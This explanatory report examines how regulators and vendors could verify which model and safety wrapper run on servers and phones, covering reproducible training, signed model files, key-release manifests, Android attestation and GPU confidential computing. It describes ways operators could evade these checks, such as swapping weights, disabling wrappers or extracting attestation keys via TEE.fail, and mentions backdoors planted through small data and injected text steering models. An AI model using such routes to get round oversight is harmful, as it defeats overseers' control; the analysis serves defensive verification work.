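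The model has 1.61 billion parameters (also called weights) and was trained on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in about 28 days on 48 GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues put the slowdown at roughly five times compared with standard software, excluding the time spent computing hashes. With hashing on, as in the actual run, their measurements imply a slowdown of nearly seven times. They limited the slowdown by doing most of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision. At the more usual 16 bits, the reproducible version was twelve times slower than standard software on a single eight-GPU machine.

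Independent parties can recompute Open-1B, an exception to the conclusion of *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that no such party can recompute a trained model, but nobody can do it alone on ordinary hardware. Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers each check some of the 80,957 steps. Together they would have to cover nearly all of them, because a trainer can plant a backdoor with only a few pieces of data. If the trainer had tampered with one step, an auditor who replayed 1,000 steps at random would have about a 1.2% chance of checking it. RepOps is proprietary, so auditors depend on a library from the company they are auditing, which is close to Thompson's problem with compilers. The limit that xz exposed also applies, because a match shows that the declared data produced the weights but not that the data was harmless.

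Larger developers have partly taken this step. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese open-weight model, as deterministic from end to end. This means DeepSeek can repeat its calculations on its own machines. Outsiders would also need the training data and recipe, but Donaghy and colleagues class DeepSeek among developers that release weights and withhold at least some of that material.

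### Repeating an answer

Repeating a single answer takes much less computation, and it bears on the third question, whether a particular file produced a particular answer. A verifier with the weights and the prompt could run the model again and compare the answers. But the same model often gives slightly different results for the same prompt, even when the software always picks the most likely next word. If verifiers have to tolerate small differences, a dishonest operator can hide changes among them.

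In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, traced most of the variation to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which numbers are added. The company rewrote the relevant code to keep the order fixed and got identical answers in 1,000 runs of one of the open Qwen models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the slowdown at about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for running models, later cut it to about 34%. Other papers give a slowdown of about 20%, but that figure is for matrix multiplication alone, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*.

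*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) avoids the slowdown by recording the conditions of each run instead of changing the software. Two runs gave identical results if they used the same GPU model, software versions, quantization, batch size and division of work among GPUs. This failed only for some models with weights quantized to whole numbers, because one piece of code added numbers in an unpredictable order. Most of these conditions stay the same while a server runs, so the operator would only have to log one extra number, the batch size, for each pass through the model.

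The verifier does not need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and predicts the exact results of four NVIDIA GPU models, including rounding errors, and tested it on a complete pass through a small Qwen model. A different quantization or GPU usually leaves different rounding errors, so the errors are evidence of which ones were used.

Other researchers try to make a model's results identical on different hardware. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results on three generations of NVIDIA GPU, but only for one type of layer, not a whole model. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) deals with models split across different numbers of GPUs. Neither Cankaya's emulator nor the three-generation test covers phone chips.

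A regulator could use Cankaya's method today if the factory's server ran an open model and the factory handed over prompts, answers and batch sizes. A smaller model passed off as the approved one would produce different numbers. With Gemini, the regulator would also need the weights, which Google does not release. In either case, the factory chooses what to hand over unless something else records the traffic. The regulator could rerun the safety wrapper on the same prompts to learn what it should have blocked, but this would not show whether the wrapper was switched on at the time.

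## Signed model files and conditional release of weights

Hardly anyone can rebuild a model's weights, so a verifier who wants to know whether a device holds the published files has to compare them with what the vendor released. A digital signature allows this wherever the files came from. Large models complicate this because their weights are often split across files, and the program that runs the model also needs a configuration file and a tokenizer, which divides text into the units the model reads.

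### One signature for many files

If the vendor signed each file separately, someone could combine signed files that were never meant to work together, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out. Signing all the files as one package would prevent this, but the vendor would have to re-sign and redistribute the whole package after changing a single setting.

The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS) avoids both problems. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, published it in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. The signing program hashes every file and lists the hashes, and the vendor signs the list. The list and signature go into a small separate file, so the model files don't change.

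The checking program first confirms the signature on the list of file hashes, then recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list, according to PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*. Red Hat tried this with one of IBM's Granite models. The check succeeded on the original files and failed after the configuration file was deleted, although the weights had not changed.

Anyone can sign a model, so the user has to specify whose signature to expect. A vendor can sign with its own key or certificate, or use Sigstore, an open-source signing service. With Sigstore, the signer logs in through an existing account, and the service issues a certificate for that identity and records the signing in a public log. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) treats a signature as a claim by the producer, and consumers must first decide whether they trust that producer.

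### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental. Both companies publish instructions for checking the signature but leave the check to the user. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which covered Hugging Face as well as registries for ordinary software, found that mandates increased the number of signatures and dedicated tools improved their quality. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that many people who run models locally use quantized copies, which the signature on the original weights does not cover.

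Vendors have begun to sign model files, but Kliukovkin (2026) found in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that checking the signatures at startup is still manual. The paper examined KServe, a widely used open-source platform for running models on clusters of servers, which usually downloads the model when it starts and runs whatever files arrive. An add-on described in Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* can check signatures automatically once an administrator has specified which model to check and which signer to expect.

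Kliukovkin, who contributes to KServe, has proposed building the signature check into KServe's downloader. The project was still reviewing the proposal in July 2026. In strict mode, the model does not start if the signature is wrong or missing, or if the checking program crashes. A milder mode issues a warning but still starts the model, and Kliukovkin says this mode does not guarantee integrity. The check need not add much time if the hashes are computed during the download. In tests with 140 gigabytes of data, this added less than 0.1% to a 37-minute download, while computing the hashes afterwards added 53%.

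The proposal would protect an honest operator if someone tampered with their storage. It assumes that the people who administer the servers are trustworthy, so it would not stop a device owner who wants to run an altered model.

### Withholding the key

A vendor has more control if it encrypts the weights and releases the key only to software it has approved. The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) is a proposed open standard for doing this on a customer's machine. OPAQUE, a company that runs AI inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), released it in September 2026 as a developer preview. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that customers increasingly ask AI companies to install valuable models on infrastructure the customers control.

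The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and sets the conditions for unlocking them. It lists the measurements of approved serving programs, which load the model and answer requests, and the hardware evidence they must supply. The model's builder and a custodian both sign these conditions. The custodian runs the key broker, a service that decides whether to release the key. When a serving program starts on the customer's machine, the decision goes as follows:

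1. The program asks the broker for a challenge, and the broker sends one that it will accept only once.
2. The processor signs a statement containing the challenge, the program's measurement and a temporary public key that belongs to the program. If the conditions require it, the GPU supplies evidence as well.
3. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, whether any of them has been revoked, and whether the evidence is fresh. It also looks for the measurement on the manifest's list.
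4. If everything is in order, the broker encrypts the key to the weights so that only the program holding the matching temporary key can read it.

The temporary key is meant to stop someone from presenting another machine's evidence, because they could not read the weights key they received in return.

Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, runs a small example in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. Two requests use the same manifest and differ only in their measurements, one of which represents a modified serving program.

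| Check | Approved program | Modified program |
|---|---|---|
| Builder and custodian have signed the manifest | Yes | Yes |
| Request uses a new challenge | Yes | Yes |
| Measurement is on the manifest's list | Yes | No |
| Broker releases the key | Yes | No |

The broker withholds the key regardless of how large or harmful the change is. Even a security fix to the measured software would change the hash, and the builder and custodian would have to approve the new measurement before the broker released the key. The broker must also be configured beforehand to use the right manifest. Otherwise a customer could submit its own list of approved programs with valid signatures.

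This demonstration ran the broker and the serving program in one ordinary Python process, using synthetic evidence instead of evidence from an actual chip, a placeholder key, and no weights. The public test suite passes all 91 of its checks, but it also uses synthetic certificates and skips the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. The demonstration and the test suite show that the decision logic works as written, but not that the hardware can keep the weights from the customer.

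Pogorelec reports that OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The cloud servers are an easier case than WCM is meant for, because a cloud customer cannot open the machine. The broker could not distinguish an authorised hardware key from one an attacker had extracted, and researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips.

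An approved serving program can still be unsafe. If it has a function for exporting the weights, it will still have that function after passing attestation, as the Agentic AI Foundation article notes. Someone has to review the program before its measurement goes on the approved list.

### Evidence about the machine and about the files

Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, also from September 2026, describes a broader pattern for edge AI, which runs on or near the device that produces the data, such as a vehicle or a factory machine. Before releasing weights, keys or data to it, the verifier decides whether to trust the runtime (the platform and software that will run the model) and the files the runtime will load. Attestation provides evidence about the runtime, and provenance, a record of where each file came from and how it was built, provides evidence about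 the files.

With attestation alone, the factory's server could prove that it was running the approved serving program even if that program had loaded a poisoned copy of the weights. Including the weights in the measurement, as in Bicakci's design, would reveal a swapped file but not how the vendor made its own file. With provenance alone, the files could be genuine, but someone in control of the operating system could still read or change the weights in memory. Kliukovkin's proposal for KServe has a similar weakness because it checks the files only once, when the model starts, and other software with access to the same storage could change them afterwards.

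Microsoft wants a model file's provenance to include both a signature and evidence from the machine that built the file that it was running approved software. Kettle provides similar evidence for compiled programs. Microsoft would also require provenance for the documents a model searches and the descriptions of its tools, because these affect what the model does. A signed document can still contain text that leads the model to do something harmful.

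Microsoft assumes that such text will sometimes succeed, so it places a mediator between the model and whatever the model can act on. The mediator is an ordinary program with fixed rules that allows only listed actions and releases passwords only for those actions. It is a kind of safety wrapper, and in Microsoft's pattern the machine has to attest to it too. If the measurement covers the wrapper, an owner who removes it loses access to the weights or passwords that depend on the measurement. That gives the owner a reason to leave the wrapper in place, which a signature on the weights does not.

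Software can change after a check, so Microsoft's design requires a machine to keep supplying fresh evidence after each release. The machine's access expires when the evidence no longer matches the approved state. WCM similarly requires a serving program to stop answering requests and wipe the key if it fails to renew its authorisation in time. Siddique cautions that the Python example cannot prove that a real system has erased the key from memory. Microsoft's article reports no tests of its design.

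### Devices that stay offline

Leases are harder to use on a device without a connection. The device can't receive new rules, or notice that the vendor has withdrawn a flawed serving program or that a chip maker has revoked a compromised key. Microsoft says such devices must do their own verification and enforcement. They should run risky operations only where the hardware can protect the assets and provide acceptable evidence, and otherwise postpone them or check again first.

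WCM stops when the authorisation lapses, so the device must be able to measure how much time has passed. According to the Agentic AI Foundation article, deployment teams should connect the renewal mechanism to a suitable time source. On a machine that the customer controls, the lease can be no more reliable than that time source.

A shorter lease reduces how long a withdrawn program can keep running, but also how long a factory can use its model without a connection. A one-day lease limits both to a day. With a one-year lease, the factory can get through almost any outage, but a program with a known flaw might keep running for months. Google's connected product, with its 30-minute limit, is at the short end.

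Some customers may want an air-gapped server because the vendor cannot switch it off. With a lease, the vendor or custodian could do so by declining to renew. A broker inside the customer's building would reduce this dependence, but it would also put the keys on the premises of the customer, from whom the vendor wants to protect them.

A signed but unencrypted file has no lease, so its signature remains valid even after the vendor withdraws that version or releases a newer one. Kliukovkin proposes that the checking program look for the expected model name and, where possible, the version, as well as the signer. The proposal does not settle how to confirm that a signed version is still current. Air-gapped sites cannot use Sigstore checks that need the public log, so they have to rely on keys or certificates stored on site.

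### Who sees the evidence

Siddique told Pogorelec that "WCM protects the model from the customer". The evidence goes to the key broker, which enforces conditions that the builder and custodian have signed. Microsoft says evidence can serve customers who want to contain a model's behaviour, publishers who want to protect their models, and integrators who check the supply chain. It does not mention regulators or foreign states.

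If the parties shared the manifest and attestations with a regulator, it could see which weights and software they had approved and confirm that the key request came from the approved program. The regulator would still need the program's source code or an independent audit to find out whether the program contained a safety wrapper.

OPAQUE has taken two steps that would make sharing evidence easier. It says two independent builds of WCM's software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. In August, OPAQUE (2026), with AMD, Intel and other organisations, announced TRACE, an open standard for evidence about AI systems as they run. Evidence in a common format is easier for an outsider to check, but the parties still have to agree to share it.

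Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has a stronger reason than a vendor using WCM to open its system to outsiders. It uses confidential computing to assure business customers that neither it nor the cloud provider can see their data, according to Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*. To help convince them, Cohere plans to publish all the software that serves the model, so that independent auditors can check that the software does not log, export or leak data. A vendor using WCM wants proof from the customer, which it can get without showing anything to an outsider.

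## Android: a phone that reports what it runs

On Android phones, Google uses isolation like WCM's mainly to protect the phone's user. An assistant that reads someone's messages, emails and calendar collects a lot of private data in one place, and an attacker who takes over the operating system could normally read all of it. In October 2026 Google announced the on-device AI seal, or AISeal, which keeps such data in a protected virtual machine. This is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and it is meant to keep even Android from accessing the data.

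Android can also produce a signed report of the software that a protected virtual machine has loaded. In principle, this lets a remote verifier check part of what runs on someone else's phone.

### What works now and what Google plans

*Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes a vault that several programs share, which saves memory and battery. They describe one part, the database, as already in use. It stores and indexes personal data in encrypted form. The database currently uses Android's AppSearch software, but a manufacturer can substitute its own.

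Running models inside the vault is still planned. Ang and Jiang say it will come through "future integrations with AICore", the Android service that manages AI models on the phone. They also want AI agents to work there. In their example, an assistant looks up the user's appointments, has a model summarise them, and passes only the summary to the rest of the phone.

For now, AICore runs Google's small Gemini Nano model on devices with Android 14 or later, according to Google's *About Android AICore*. Most other software on the phone cannot connect to AICore, which has no direct internet access. Android enforces these limits, so they offer little protection against someone who controls Android.

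Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) presents AISeal as part of Android 17. That version reached Google's Pixel phones on June 16, and Bayton, in *New in Android 17 for enterprise*, expected other manufacturers to start releasing it late in the third quarter.

### How the phone isolates a virtual machine

The isolation comes from pKVM, a hypervisor, which is a program that divides a computer among virtual machines. Arm processors, which most phones use, have several levels of privilege. Apps run at the lowest level, and the kernel, the core of Android, runs one level up. pKVM runs at a higher level than the kernel, so it can block the kernel from accessing parts of the memory.

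When a protected virtual machine starts, Android gives it some memory. pKVM records the new owner and blocks Android from reading that memory, as Google's *AVF architecture* explains. When the virtual machine stops, pKVM wipes the memory before returning it. Some phone components can read memory without going through the main processor, and pKVM needs extra hardware on the chip to control them. If the chip maker has not met Google's requirements for this, pKVM cannot keep the virtual machine's data confidential.

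According to *Security*, Google's guide to these protections, the privileged part of pKVM has roughly 10,000 lines of code, compared with 20 million for the whole Linux kernel, so there are fewer places for mistakes. Google is also supporting academic work that aims to prove mathematically that the compiled hypervisor keeps its guarantees.

Android decides when a protected virtual machine gets processor time and memory, so an attacker who controls Android can stop the virtual machine but cannot look inside it. This matters little for keeping secrets, but a safety wrapper works only while it is running. If the wrapper ran inside the virtual machine and the model ran outside it, the model might keep running after the attacker stopped the wrapper.

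Many phones let their owners unlock them and replace the operating system, including pKVM. When this happens, Google wipes the user's data and no longer trusts the phone's hypervisor. A separate certificate records how the phone started up. A remote party can use it to see that the phone is unlocked, so the owner should not be able to pass it off as unchanged.

### From a factory key to a fresh certificate

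The signed report relies on a chain of certificates that begins when the phone starts. Google's *VM Remote Attestation* sets out the process, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Before the phone is sold, its maker registers a public key for it with Google's provisioning server. The matching secret stays in the phone.
2. Each time the phone starts, every layer of software gets its own pair of keys and a certificate for them. The certificates form a chain from the phone's secret to the virtual machine. This scheme is called DICE.
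3. The phone starts a small intermediate virtual machine. The firmware that launches it checks it and adds a marker to its certificates.
4. Google's server checks that the chain begins with a registered key and has the right markers. A malicious virtual machine posing as the intermediate one would lack the firmware's marker, and the server would reject it.
5. The verifier sends a challenge to the program it wants to check, which runs in another protected virtual machine on the same phone. The program passes the challenge on with a request for attestation.
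6. The intermediate virtual machine compares that program's chain with its own and certifies what the program's virtual machine has loaded.
7. The program receives a secret key that no other software has, along with certificates that lead back to Google's server. It sends the certificates to the verifier.

Google's server only needs to recognise the intermediate virtual machine, which can then attest to many different programs. The verifier has to trust that Google recognises genuine phones correctly and that manufacturers register only genuine keys. On a server, the chip maker has a similar role.

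The program can use its new key to sign whatever it sends afterwards, including a model's answers, much as in Bicakci's design.

### What the certificate reveals about a model

The last certificate in the chain describes the virtual machine. It has one entry for each software package that the virtual machine loaded.

| Field | What it holds | Use to the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| attestationChallenge | The verifier's own challenge | Shows that the certificate is fresh |
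| isVmSecure | True only if every stage in the chain ran in normal mode | Exposes a stage running in, for example, a debugging mode |
| name | The name of a package | Identifies the program |
| securityVersion | A version number | Helps to spot an outdated package |
| codeHash | A hash of the package's code | Can be compared with a reference value |
| authorityHash | A hash that identifies who vouched for the package | Shows whether it came from the expected publisher |

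The list covers app packages (APKs) and packages that contain parts of the Android system (APEXes). It has no field for a model file. Weights that a developer packed into an app would be part of a listed package, and changing them should change that package's hash. Weights that the app downloads later as ordinary data do not appear in the list.

Large models usually arrive as data, separate from the program that loads them. Google's *Gemini Nano* explains that AICore fetches its models over the internet through another app. If AICore worked the same way inside the vault, the certificate would identify the loading program but not the model. Someone could then swap in a quantized or fine-tuned version without changing any field in the certificate.

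The program itself could close this gap by checking the weights. Like the pointer to the weights in Bicakci's design, the listed package could contain the hash of the approved weights. It could then refuse to load any others. A verifier would have to read the package's source code, or rely on someone who has, to know that it does this. That may not be possible for Google's own features. *Private Compute Core Architecture* (2022) describes the part of Android that has handled private data for such features since before AISeal, and says that the features can be closed source.

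A safety wrapper is easier to cover than the weights, because most wrappers are programs and a program would be on the list. If the wrapper is on the list, the virtual machine loaded it, but that doesn't show that the wrapper screened a particular answer.

The certificate also describes only one virtual machine. An ordinary app on the same phone could be running Gemma 4 or any other open model, with or without its safeguards, and the certificate would not change. A company can therefore use the certificate to identify the program on the phone that its service is communicating with, but a regulator cannot use it to find out which models the phone runs, even if every check succeeds.

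### Phones that cannot answer

A verifier will also encounter phones that return no certificate. The attestation document says that the feature currently supports only virtual machines running Microdroid, a cut-down version of Android that Google supplies. Chip makers and manufacturers can define their own protected virtual machines, according to Google's *Protected Virtual Machine Firmware*, but the attestation does not yet cover those that run another operating system. The same restriction applies to AISeal, so a third party could use this attestation to check the vault only if the vault runs on Microdroid or Google extends support to other systems.

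Manufacturers can also switch off the feature, which is on by default. One setting disables it when they build the phone's software, and another disables it when the phone starts.

Google's documents differ on whether manufacturers must support attestation. The attestation document calls the feature "strongly recommended" from Android 15. Google's *Run VmAttestationTests for vendor API >= 202504*, a note accompanying a change to Android's test code, says it is "becoming a must feature" under the April 2025 version of Google's vendor requirements. Slashdot's *Android 15's Virtual Machine Mandate is Aimed at Improving Security* relays a report that Google had already made the underlying virtualisation framework compulsory on all new mobile chips launching with Android 15.

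A missing certificate could therefore mean that the phone is old, that its maker disabled the feature, or that someone has tampered with it. A verifier who rejects every such phone will exclude many honest owners, but accepting them all gives dishonest owners an easy excuse for a missing certificate.

Only apps signed with the phone's platform key, which the manufacturer controls, may request a protected virtual machine. Independent developers and auditors would therefore need the manufacturer's cooperation to run a checking program in one.

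### What the Level 5 certificate covers

All of this depends on pKVM working correctly, and Google has had outsiders test that. Google's *Android’s pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software to Achieve Prestigious SESIP Level* (2025) announced that the hypervisor reached Level 5, the highest level of SESIP, a scheme for evaluating the security of connected devices. The testing company DEKRA evaluated it, and the certification body TrustCB issued the certificate on July 30, 2025. pKVM is the only product that TrustCB publicly lists at that level.

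Level 5 includes the most demanding grade of penetration testing in the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. Evaluators assume that attackers are skilled and well funded and may have inside knowledge and access. A certificate based on this testing is stronger evidence than a vendor's description of its own design. Google points out that many of the trusted execution environments in use have a lower certification or none.

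But it is evidence about a single component. DEKRA's *Strengthening Digital Trust for IoT Devices* (2025) states that the evaluation "comprised software only" and that DEKRA defined its scope with Google. The evaluation did not test the phone's chip, which pKVM relies on to block unwanted access to memory. pKVM also relies on the bootloader to verify the kernel at start-up and on firmware that is more privileged than pKVM. Owners have physical access to their phones and can attack the hardware directly, as researchers have done with server processors. The certificate also predates the announcement of AISeal by more than a year and does not cover the programs in the vault, Google's provisioning server or any model.

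TrustCB's entry is for "pKVM Hypervisor Version 14-6.1", which appears to refer to the Android 14 edition of Linux kernel 6.1. If so, the certified code is three Android generations older than Android 17. Google compiles pKVM together with the kernel, so the hypervisor on a new phone probably differs from the one DEKRA tested.

Some phones may not use pKVM. Around the time of Android 14, the chip maker Qualcomm wrote that it had replaced pKVM on its chips with its own hypervisor, Gunyah, though that may have changed since. A certificate for pKVM would not cover Gunyah. Google says it will require manufacturers to use isolation that meets the same level of security for various operations. A verifier who wants to rely on the certificate has to find out which hypervisor and version a phone runs.

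### Apple's description and Apple's attestation

Apple has published a good deal about the design of its on-device models. Its 2025 technical report describes one with about 3 billion parameters and weights compressed to 2 bits each. Such reports show what Apple built, but they contain no measurements from any particular iPhone.

Apple's App Attest supplies evidence from a particular device. A developer's server can use it to confirm that a request comes from a genuine copy of the developer's app on genuine Apple hardware. The evidence concerns the app and does not include a hash of Apple's model, so a verifier cannot use it to identify the model running on the iPhone. The same is largely true of an Android phone whose weights arrive as data.

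### Who decides which phones are genuine

Google's counterpart to App Attest is the Play Integrity API, which tells an app's developer whether the phone and the app meet Google's standards. Opponents of both services include the developers of GrapheneOS, a security-focused operating system based on Android. *Attestation News* (Tsai, 2026) quotes their argument that hardware attestation "will increasingly lock out hardware and OS competition". Play Integrity already requires hardware attestation for its strongest rating and is gradually extending the requirement to a more widely used one. The main users of attestation so far are banks and government services, but Apple and Google encourage every service to adopt it. GrapheneOS's developers argue that the two companies' real purpose is to stop people from using products that Apple and Google have not approved, and that the companies wrongly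 present this as security.

The same dispute has arisen in the European Union's open-source age-verification project, whose app is meant to let people prove they are over a certain age without giving their name or exact date of birth. The project's documentation listed checks based on Play Integrity and App Attest. One critic urged the developers to drop these checks, arguing that they would make Europe more dependent on American companies. A maintainer later confirmed that attestation tied to the phone's hardware is mandatory.

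Critics worry that attestation will shut out people who use Linux or a modified version of Android, and those who compile the app themselves. In the last case, attestation can work against the kind of checking that Debian encourages. Someone who reads the source code, builds the app and runs that build has good reason to trust it, but a service that accepts only the official copy will reject it.

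The project has this rule because, if the proof of age were an ordinary file, one adult could copy it for any number of children, or someone could write a modified app that reused it. Keys locked in the phone's hardware are meant to prevent both. App developers have similar concerns. Simon Støvring welcomed App Attest's arrival on the Mac because it will help protect the servers behind the AI features in his app, Canvases.

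Attestation can also protect the phone's owner. Google says criminals distribute altered versions of Android that look official but secretly compromise the device. Android 17 therefore adds a screen, first on Pixel phones, that shows whether the build is official. Gadget Hacks reports that, according to Google, the feature "does not apply to custom ROMs or forks", meaning modified versions of Android such as GrapheneOS. If the phone is compromised, the attacker may control what the screen shows, as with the hash display on Dominion's voting machine. Android Authority noticed what looks like an option to run the check from a second device, which could avoid this problem, but Google had not explained how it works.

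The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Attestation can reveal that a phone runs software other than the maker's, and the EU project makes a sound case for using it against copied credentials. But a careful user's GrapheneOS and a criminal's altered Android both differ from the official build, and somebody has to decide which to accept. A service could decide for itself from the hashes and signing keys it receives, but if it uses Play Integrity, it largely leaves the decision to Google, which competes with the systems it is judging.

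If a regulator required attested AI models on phones, Apple and Google would gain the same influence over AI, and both companies supply their own models. Bicakci suggests that a regulator, standards body or consortium should keep the list of approved hashes. This would reduce the two companies' influence, although the phone's certificates would still lead back to the company that issued them.

Google is setting up a public ledger of the production versions of its Android apps, to which it can add entries but not change old ones. Google says it did not intend to release any Google-signed app that is missing from the ledger. The ledger would therefore help expose a special version made for one target. It does not help GrapheneOS users, who still depend on each bank or government service to accept their phones.

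## Intel, AMD and Nvidia processors: attestation when the checked party owns the machine

Attestations on servers lead back to the chip makers, much as those on Android phones lead back to Google. Intel and AMD supply the main processor in most servers, and NVIDIA supplies most of the graphics processors (GPUs) that do a large model's calculations. All three sell chips that can run programs inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), which they call confidential computing. The typical customer rents computers from a cloud provider and does not want the provider to see its data. A regulator who used the same chips to check the factory's server would have a harder problem, because the factory owns the machine and can open it.

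### What the chips promise

Encryption protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but a computer normally has to decrypt data to work on it. According to cryptographer Bruce Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), trusted execution environments (TEEs) address this by separating three roles: the cloud provider runs the chip, the processor maker secures it, and the customer controls the data, which the provider cannot see.

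Intel's main version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Both protect a whole virtual machine from the hypervisor, the host operating system and any administrator who works through them. An older Intel technology, SGX, protects selected parts of a single program. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX after its upcoming server processors and concentrate on TDX. Running a large model is more convenient in a whole virtual machine, but the virtual machine includes an operating system, so a verifier must trust more code.

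Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, distinguish between the confidentiality, integrity and availability that a trusted computer can offer. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA promises the first two for models on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA cannot promise availability, because whoever has the machine can unplug it.

### Combining the processor's attestation with the GPU's

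Protecting only the main processor would leave the weights exposed on the GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how NVIDIA extends the protection. Together with NVIDIA's later account of its attestation service, the process is roughly this:

1. NVIDIA builds a secret signing key into each GPU at the factory. When the GPU starts, it runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
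2. A confidential virtual machine starts on the Intel or AMD processor, which measures its software.
3. NVIDIA's driver in the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on a key, and from then on they encrypt what they send each other.
4. The processor and the GPU each supply signed evidence, and the attestation service compares it with reference values.
5. If everything matches, the virtual machine can receive secrets, such as the key to the weights, and start the model.

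The GPU's evidence covers the GPU, its firmware and its settings. The safety wrapper and the program that loads the weights run in the virtual machine, so a verifier has to check for them in the processor's measurement. The verifier depends on two chip makers, and a failure in the processor can make the GPU's evidence worthless.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* notes that attestation typically happens once, at start-up. The verifier would still need something like Bicakci's signed records of inputs and outputs to connect a particular answer to the attested software.

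Large models often run on several GPUs at once. In the eight-GPU Hopper arrangement that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, data passes between the GPUs unencrypted, but Blackwell encrypts it.

### What the protection costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the performance overhead on a server with an Intel processor and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each test with confidential computing on and off, changing nothing else.

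| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Answering requests on one GPU, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Answering requests on four GPUs, tuned software | About 1.5% |
| Answering requests on eight GPUs, tuned software | About 3% |
| Answering requests with unsuitable software or workloads | 30 to 40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13% |

Much of the avoidable slowdown comes from the commands the processor sends to the GPU. Each command took about 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In a simulated model that needed about 181 commands for each step, protection made a step take 2.4 times as long. Combining all the commands for a step into one reduced the slowdown to 4%. Software cannot remove the delay from encrypting traffic between GPUs, which accounts for all of the slowdown in training.

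NVIDIA's own tests, published in July 2026, used the newer B300 and a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. The company advertises 98% of normal performance, but in its table, tokens per second fell by more than 2% in 12 of the 14 settings. The losses ranged from 1% to 7.5%.

Both sets of figures come from interested parties, since NVIDIA sells the chips and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. But the figures are fairly similar, and even a 7.5% slowdown is small next to the 34% from the software that makes a model's answers exactly repeatable. Speed is no longer a strong reason to avoid attestation when a model is answering requests. Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection works.

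### What the makers exclude

In an April technical paper, Intel (2026) describes two modes of its memory protection. The stronger mode stores a short check value with each small block of memory so that the processor can detect changes.

| Guarantee | Against software on the machine | Against someone with access to the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can read the protected memory | Yes | Partly |
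| Nobody can alter it unnoticed | Yes | No in the basic mode, partly in the stronger one |
| Nobody can put back old contents unnoticed | Yes | No |

AMD places physical attacks outside SEV-SNP's scope, as it states in AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

Nertney and Mandakolathur claim more for NVIDIA's system, saying it protects against "basic" physical attacks and excluding only "sophisticated" ones. One stated goal is to prevent devices attached to the server's memory connections from leaking data. But NVIDIA relies on Intel or AMD to protect that memory, and neither company promises that much protection. At Intel, Kodalapura lists "simple physical attack protection" among TDX's objectives. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a guide for people securing AI systems, repeats one company's claim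 that such hardware is "tamper-proof against physical access". A regulator relying on that guide would expect far more protection than Intel offers in its table.

### Why Intel accepted weaker physical protection

Intel first released SGX on personal computers, where it protected a small area of memory and could detect physical tampering with that memory. A server running a large model may have terabytes to protect. To detect that someone has replaced a block's contents with an older copy, the processor would have to track the latest version of every block, which takes memory and time.

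Intel chose a form of encryption that needs no such records. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, so Intel promises secrecy only against someone who sees the encrypted memory once, for example after a restart. Programs can mix in fresh random values each time they store a secret, but Intel says this takes extra storage. In the stronger mode, Intel keeps the check values in space that would otherwise help to correct memory errors, so they take no extra memory or bandwidth but make the server somewhat less reliable.

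NVIDIA was able to protect messages between the processor and the GPU more strictly than memory. It encrypts each message with a number that changes every time, so repeated messages look different and the receiver rejects an old one. This adds little overhead because messages arrive in order and both ends can count them. Programs read and write memory in any order, so a single running count would not be enough there.

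This is a reasonable trade-off for a cloud customer. The whole virtual machine is protected and slows down only slightly, and the provider's locks and guards keep most people away from the hardware.

### Published failures

SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* describes TEE.fail, an attack that researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed in October 2025. Someone with physical access and less than $1,000 worth of parts can use it to extract secret keys, including attestation keys, from Intel's and AMD's TEEs. The researchers said GPU attestation fails too because it relies on the processor's confidential virtual machine. AMD replied that it plans no fix because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) likewise states that the research does not change the company's earlier position.

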